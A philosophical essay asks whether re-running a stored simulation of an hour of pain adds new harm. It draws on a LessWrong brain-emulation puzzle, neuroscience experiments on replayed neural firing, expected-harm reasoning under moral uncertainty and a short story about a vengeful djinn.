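In 2030 a machine runs a simulation that contains an hour of severe pain. The program, its starting state and its inputs survive, and in 2130 a research group asks the archivist who keeps them for permission to run it again. The archivist can't learn by watching the victim whether a second run adds the same amount of harm again, because the victim will scream at the same steps and say the same words either way.

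### A fresh harm or a finished one

One argument for counting the repeat as a new harm is that it puts a person in pain. She is in agony while the machine runs, and it doesn't help her that the same hour happened a century ago. Bostrom's argument from copied pain rests on the same judgment. On this view the thousandth run is exactly as bad as the second, because she doesn't get used to the pain from one run to the next.

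A repeat might add no harm for at least two reasons. If Unification is true, the repeat contains no pain that the first run didn't already contain. Someone who accepts Duplication could instead extend Kent's replication futility from good lives to bad ones, and hold that repeating a pain makes nothing worse. On either view, no run after the first adds any harm. If repeats instead matter less and less, the thousandth run might add h/1,000, where h is the harm of the first run. If each run counts half as much as the one before, the thousandth adds h/2^999, which is less than h/10^300.

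*Law without law* (2017) defends the more radical position that an observer is an abstract pattern of information that no computer can create or destroy. What the observer experiences next depends only on her present state and on which simple computations would continue it. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) develops the same approach and denies that the laws of any surrounding world determine what you become next. On this theory, a *closed* simulation, one that takes in no data from outside, "merely displays" its world. Running one that contains torture no more hurts the victims than watching a war documentary hurts the soldiers in it. But if outsiders intervene or talk to the simulated creature, their choices affect what it experiences, and torturing it becomes a real "mind crime".

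This excuses the 2030 run as fully as the repeat, so it won't help anyone who thinks the first run was a crime and wonders whether the second would be too. It also doesn't settle the case where researchers talked to the victim in 2030 and the group in 2130 feeds their logged words back in. Nobody in 2130 influences her, but the log carries information from the outside world, and a closed simulation, by definition, receives none.

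### John Smith, hurt and restored

*an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called asr, approaches the repeat through five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Does anything compute the states? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Someone scans John Smith's brain, tortures him, and restores his mind and body as though nothing had happened | Yes, his brain does |
| B | A computer simulates ten seconds of his torture, over and over | Yes |
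| C | A computer stores every state from B, then loads the stored states into memory one after another | No, it reads them |
| D | As C, but with the states encrypted under a short key that nobody has any longer | No |
| E | As C, but encrypted under a random key as long as the data | No |

Asr assumes that A is wrong and sees no moral difference between a computer and a brain, so B is wrong too. C has the same sequence of states as B, D stores those states in another format, and E changes only the encryption. But E amounts to writing random bytes into memory, which can't matter morally. So either A was not wrong or two neighboring stages differ morally, and asr couldn't find which two.

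The amount of data is large but not absurd. At one byte per synapse and one step per millisecond, ten seconds of a simulation with 120 trillion synapses comes to 1.2 million terabytes. One commenter doubted that a byte could capture a synapse, and asr replied that the figure was only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

E differs from D. The two-digit program's recording (00, 01, 11, 10) is 00011110 as one string. Encrypting it means flipping each digit that lines up with a 1 in a random key of the same length. The key 10110100 gives 10101010. But the key 10110010 would decrypt 10101010 to 00011000, the history in which the second input was 0. Without the key, the stored digits don't favor either history. Similarly, E's bytes could equally well decrypt to a happy John Smith or a suffering one. D's key is so short that almost certainly only one possible key yields a working brain, which is in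 pain.

The assumption that each run is conscious applies to every loop of B but not to C, because from C onward the machine doesn't apply the program's rule, so there is no run. This doesn't prove that C is painless, but anyone who thinks it hurts needs a further argument. Making the recording for C also requires one pass through B, and several of the commenters think the torture happens during that pass. One of them holds that a computation has its interesting properties only while it is running, and that stored results lack them.

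Encryption by itself doesn't remove the pain. Cryptographers can run computations on encrypted data without decrypting it, and Aaronson asks whether simulating your brain this way would produce your consciousness if the only key were in another galaxy. The machine still applies a rule at each step, and a different input would lead to a different result. It looks like B with its contents hidden. A commenter who thought C to E were probably harmless was unsure about this version.

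The commenters also disagree about the loops in B. One is confident that any process that computes the states of an experience involves that experience. This commenter leans towards adding up repeats like any other separate events, but has conflicting intuitions. Another has the instinct that each mental state happens only once, however often someone repeats the calculation.

A third falls in between and concerns lookup tables. If one giant table stored the responses of John's whole brain, consulting it again would probably cause no experience beyond any caused by compiling it. If each table covered only a single neuron, and a simulation had to combine billions of lookups, each run would probably cause further experience. This seems plausible, since the second machine has to work out how the neurons affect one another every time.

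### A coin toss at every step

Asr then proposes a machine like the one in the second section, which at each step either computes the next state or reads it from storage, at random. The states are the same either way, and an observer can't tell which the machine did. If computing the states causes suffering but reading them doesn't, the amount of suffering depends on a choice with no visible effect. This troubles asr because it poses a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

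One commenter answers that this is no worse than Russian roulette, since starting a machine that might cause suffering is wrong whether or not anyone can later find out what it did. Another points out that an error does less damage when stored states are read back than when they are computed. If a cosmic ray flips a digit during a read-back, it spoils only one state, because the next is read intact from storage. In a computed run, the error affects everything that follows.

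This difference lets us judge the mixed machine. With a fair coin, an error lasts two steps on average before a stored state wipes it out, and in 10,000 steps the longest run of computed steps is typically about a dozen. The machine can therefore hardly diverge from the recording, so by Bostrom's test of whether two processes could diverge, it is much closer to C than to B. If it read from storage only once in ten seconds, it would be close to B. The coin case therefore suggests that the distinction between computing and reading has degrees, but doesn't refute it.

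### A recording that stands guard

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) apply stage C to a living brain in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*. Scientists record every neuron's firing while a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Later, with no light, they force each neuron to fire exactly as before, and she presses the button again. Anyone who thinks she sees green the second time has to say whether she still does when the scientists block all the connections between her neurons, and then when they cut out her visual cortex, since the firing stays the same throughout. Answering yes each time leads to a conscious mind made of scattered cells, much as in Zuboff's story.

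In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a network of five neurons and attached a device that compares each neuron's activity with a recording of its earlier response to a green light and injects current only if the two differ. When they showed the network the green light again, the activity matched the recording, so the device injected nothing. If the light had been red, though, the device would have forced the network to repeat its response to green. So if a system computes only when it would also respond correctly to other inputs, attaching the device stopped the network from computing, even though it never intervened.

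Suppose the archivist has two machines that both compute every state of the painful hour and compare it with the recording. If a state didn't match, one machine would sound an alarm and the other would overwrite the state, but every state matches. It is very hard to believe that the victim is in agony in only one machine because of an instruction that never executes. Gidon and colleagues treat such results as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness at all, and they think the greater danger is crediting machines with consciousness they lack. Someone who still assumes that computation produces consciousness can say that each state must actually come from the one before. This happens in both of these machines but not in C.

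Counting C as painful has worse consequences. Schneider and Olum imagine a computer that reads brain states from magnetic tape into its memory, and ask what would change if the memory were broken and nothing could ever read it. If nothing would change, it is hard to see why loading the tape should matter, so a tape on a shelf may be an observer too. Even the contents of the tape may not matter. A program can compute the nth state from n, so a tape that lists 1, 2, 3 and so on is a compressed version of the same recording. Schneider and Olum see no clear point at which to stop this reasoning, and find that deeply troubling. The simplest way to avoid these conclusions is to deny that reading the states causes pain.

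### What a repeat can teach

A deterministic program given the same inputs always produces the same outcome, so repeating a painful simulation yields no new results. This undermines the reason people will usually give for repeating one, which is that they hope to learn something. Repeating an ordinary experiment helps because conditions vary a little from trial to trial, so the average of a thousand trials is more reliable than one. A thousand runs of the same simulation are still a sample of one, and their identical results may look very precise but show only that the program is deterministic.

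A repeat can reveal something nobody saved the first time. Perhaps the operators in 2030 kept only the victim's words, and the group wants to know what one region of her brain was doing. A full recording of the simulation's states would answer this, because those states determine anything the group could measure in a new run. But by asr's estimate, recording an hour would take 432 million terabytes. Saving one checkpoint per minute would take only 7,200 terabytes. To examine a given moment, the group would load the checkpoint before it and run forward, repeating at most a minute of pain. The amount of data stored in 2030 therefore affects how much pain later researchers will have a reason to repeat.

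The group may not need to re-run even that minute in full. If it cares about only one small region, it can compute that region alone and feed it recorded signals from the rest of the brain. Nobody suffers if the region is too small to feel pain by itself.

Checking the hardware is a weaker excuse, since any program with a known result will do, and the group can choose one that hurts nobody. If the group suspects that the recording is a forgery, it can load stored states at random, apply the rule once to each and compare the result with the next stored state. If 1% of the steps are false, 500 checks have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and together they simulate only half a second. They would probably miss a single altered step, and being certain of finding it would require recomputing the whole hour.

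Changing an input would teach the group something new, but that makes it a different hour, with its own pain to justify.

### Expected harm

The archivist may still be unsure whether a repeat hurts. Suppose her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.3 that each repeat adds the full h and 0.7 that it adds nothing. She might get 0.3 by giving Duplication 0.6 and then thinking it even odds that a second, identical pain makes things worse. The expected harm is 0.3h a run. If she also has a credence of 0.02 that reading the recording hurts as much as a run, the options compare like this:

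| | Credence that it adds h | Expected harm, once | Expected harm, 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the simulation again | 0.3 | 0.3h | 300h |
| Read the recording | 0.02 | 0.02h | 20h |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 300h is an expected harm. Either all of the runs hurt or none does, so it doesn't mean that 300 of them hurt. On these numbers, fifteen readings carry as much expected harm as one repeat.

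Suppose she moves 0.2 of her credence from the view that repeats add nothing to the view that each run counts half as much as the one before. On that second view, all the repeats together add less than one h, so the expected harm of 1,000 repeats rises from 300h to just under 300.2h. In a long series, almost all the expected harm comes from the view that every run counts in full, even if she thinks it unlikely. At a credence of 0.001 in that view, 1,000 repeats are still as bad in expectation as one certain hour of agony.

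Many people will distrust this reasoning. No observation could show that 0.3 is a better figure than 0.1, because the victim behaves identically on every view. The figure also combines doubt about a fact, how many pains there are, with doubt about a value, whether a second pain matters. People disagree about whether we should weight outcomes by our moral doubts as we do by the chance of rain. Very small credences can also dominate the calculation. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that copying a file of painful states does as much harm as a run, a data center that made a billion copies during routine backups would do 1,000h of expected harm. Copying files of happy states might do as much expected good.

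The last objection seems right about the backups, but a credence of 0.3 isn't a remote possibility, and there are serious arguments for Duplication. The archivist needs to know whether the group would gain enough to justify the run. If its work had a 10% chance of sparing a patient an equally bad hour, the expected benefit would be 0.1h. That outweighs the expected harm at a credence of 0.05 but not at 0.3, so the exact credence matters here. If the recording would answer the group's question, however, she can refuse the run at almost any credence.

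### Being willing to do it

Even if the archivist is certain, and right, that a repeat adds no harm, running it could still be wrong because of what it shows about whoever wants it. In the discussion of the John Smith puzzle, one commenter claims that even A isn't bad, since it has the same consequences as restoring a man nobody tortured and giving oneself a false memory of having tortured him. This leaves out the pain, which is surely one of the consequences. Another commenter replies that anyone who would want that memory probably enjoys the idea of being a torturer, which is relevant even in a case with no victim.

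If a man stabs his sleeping enemy, not knowing that the enemy is already dead, he has killed nobody, but we don't think well of him. An operator who repeats a simulated hour because it hurts is in the same position. He wants there to be more pain, and he is no better a person if he is mistaken about causing it. The case is different for a technician who re-runs the archive while moving it to new machines, having thought hard about the arguments and found no harm in it. If she is right, it's difficult to say what she has done wrong. But her conclusion is convenient, and people with a use for suffering simulations will be tempted to reach it too quickly.

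The original John Smith may have a complaint that doesn't depend on any of this. One commenter imagines him discovering that a million people have downloaded a file called John_Smith_Pain.Sim in a day. He would have good reason to mind even if he were sure that no copy felt anything, and the same reason if the file were only a recording.

### The djinn's revenge

In Aguirre's short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn hates one human so much that a single death or pain would not satisfy it. It wants the human to suffer "over and over and over" and believes that a computation is as good as the real thing, so it starts running simulations.

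The work is exhausting, so the djinn looks for shortcuts. At first it calculates the human's quantum state moment by moment, each from the one before. Then it finds an equivalent form of the mathematics that gives the state at any time directly. Now it worries about whether the human will suffer only a tenth as much if it calculates only a tenth of the moments. Would one moment be enough, if the human remembers suffering in it? The new form is only another way of writing the old one, so perhaps the suffering existed as soon as the djinn chose the starting state. Then the djinn accidentally imagines a version in which the human is blissfully happy, and is horrified that it may have created a great deal of joy.

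Aguirre uses the story to challenge the idea that simulated minds matter as much as biological ones. Someone who accepts that idea for ordinary runs can still identify the djinn's mistake. The slow method computes each moment from the one before, whereas the shortcut computes every moment directly from the starting state, so no moment brings about the next. If pain requires that connection, the djinn has calculated a description of the suffering without producing any. This repeats the step from B to C, except that here the machine still does a lot of mathematics.

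Even with the slow method, exact repetition is a poor form of revenge. The djinn presumably wants the human to dread the next round and to despair by the hundredth, but the human experiences every exact repeat as the first. To produce that despair, the djinn would have to let the human remember earlier rounds, and the rounds would then form one long torture instead of exact repeats. Exact repetition might still give the djinn a larger total of pain, if Duplication is true and repeated pains count. But the djinn couldn't verify this, because the thousandth run looks exactly like the first from the outside, and the human inside can't tell them apart either.
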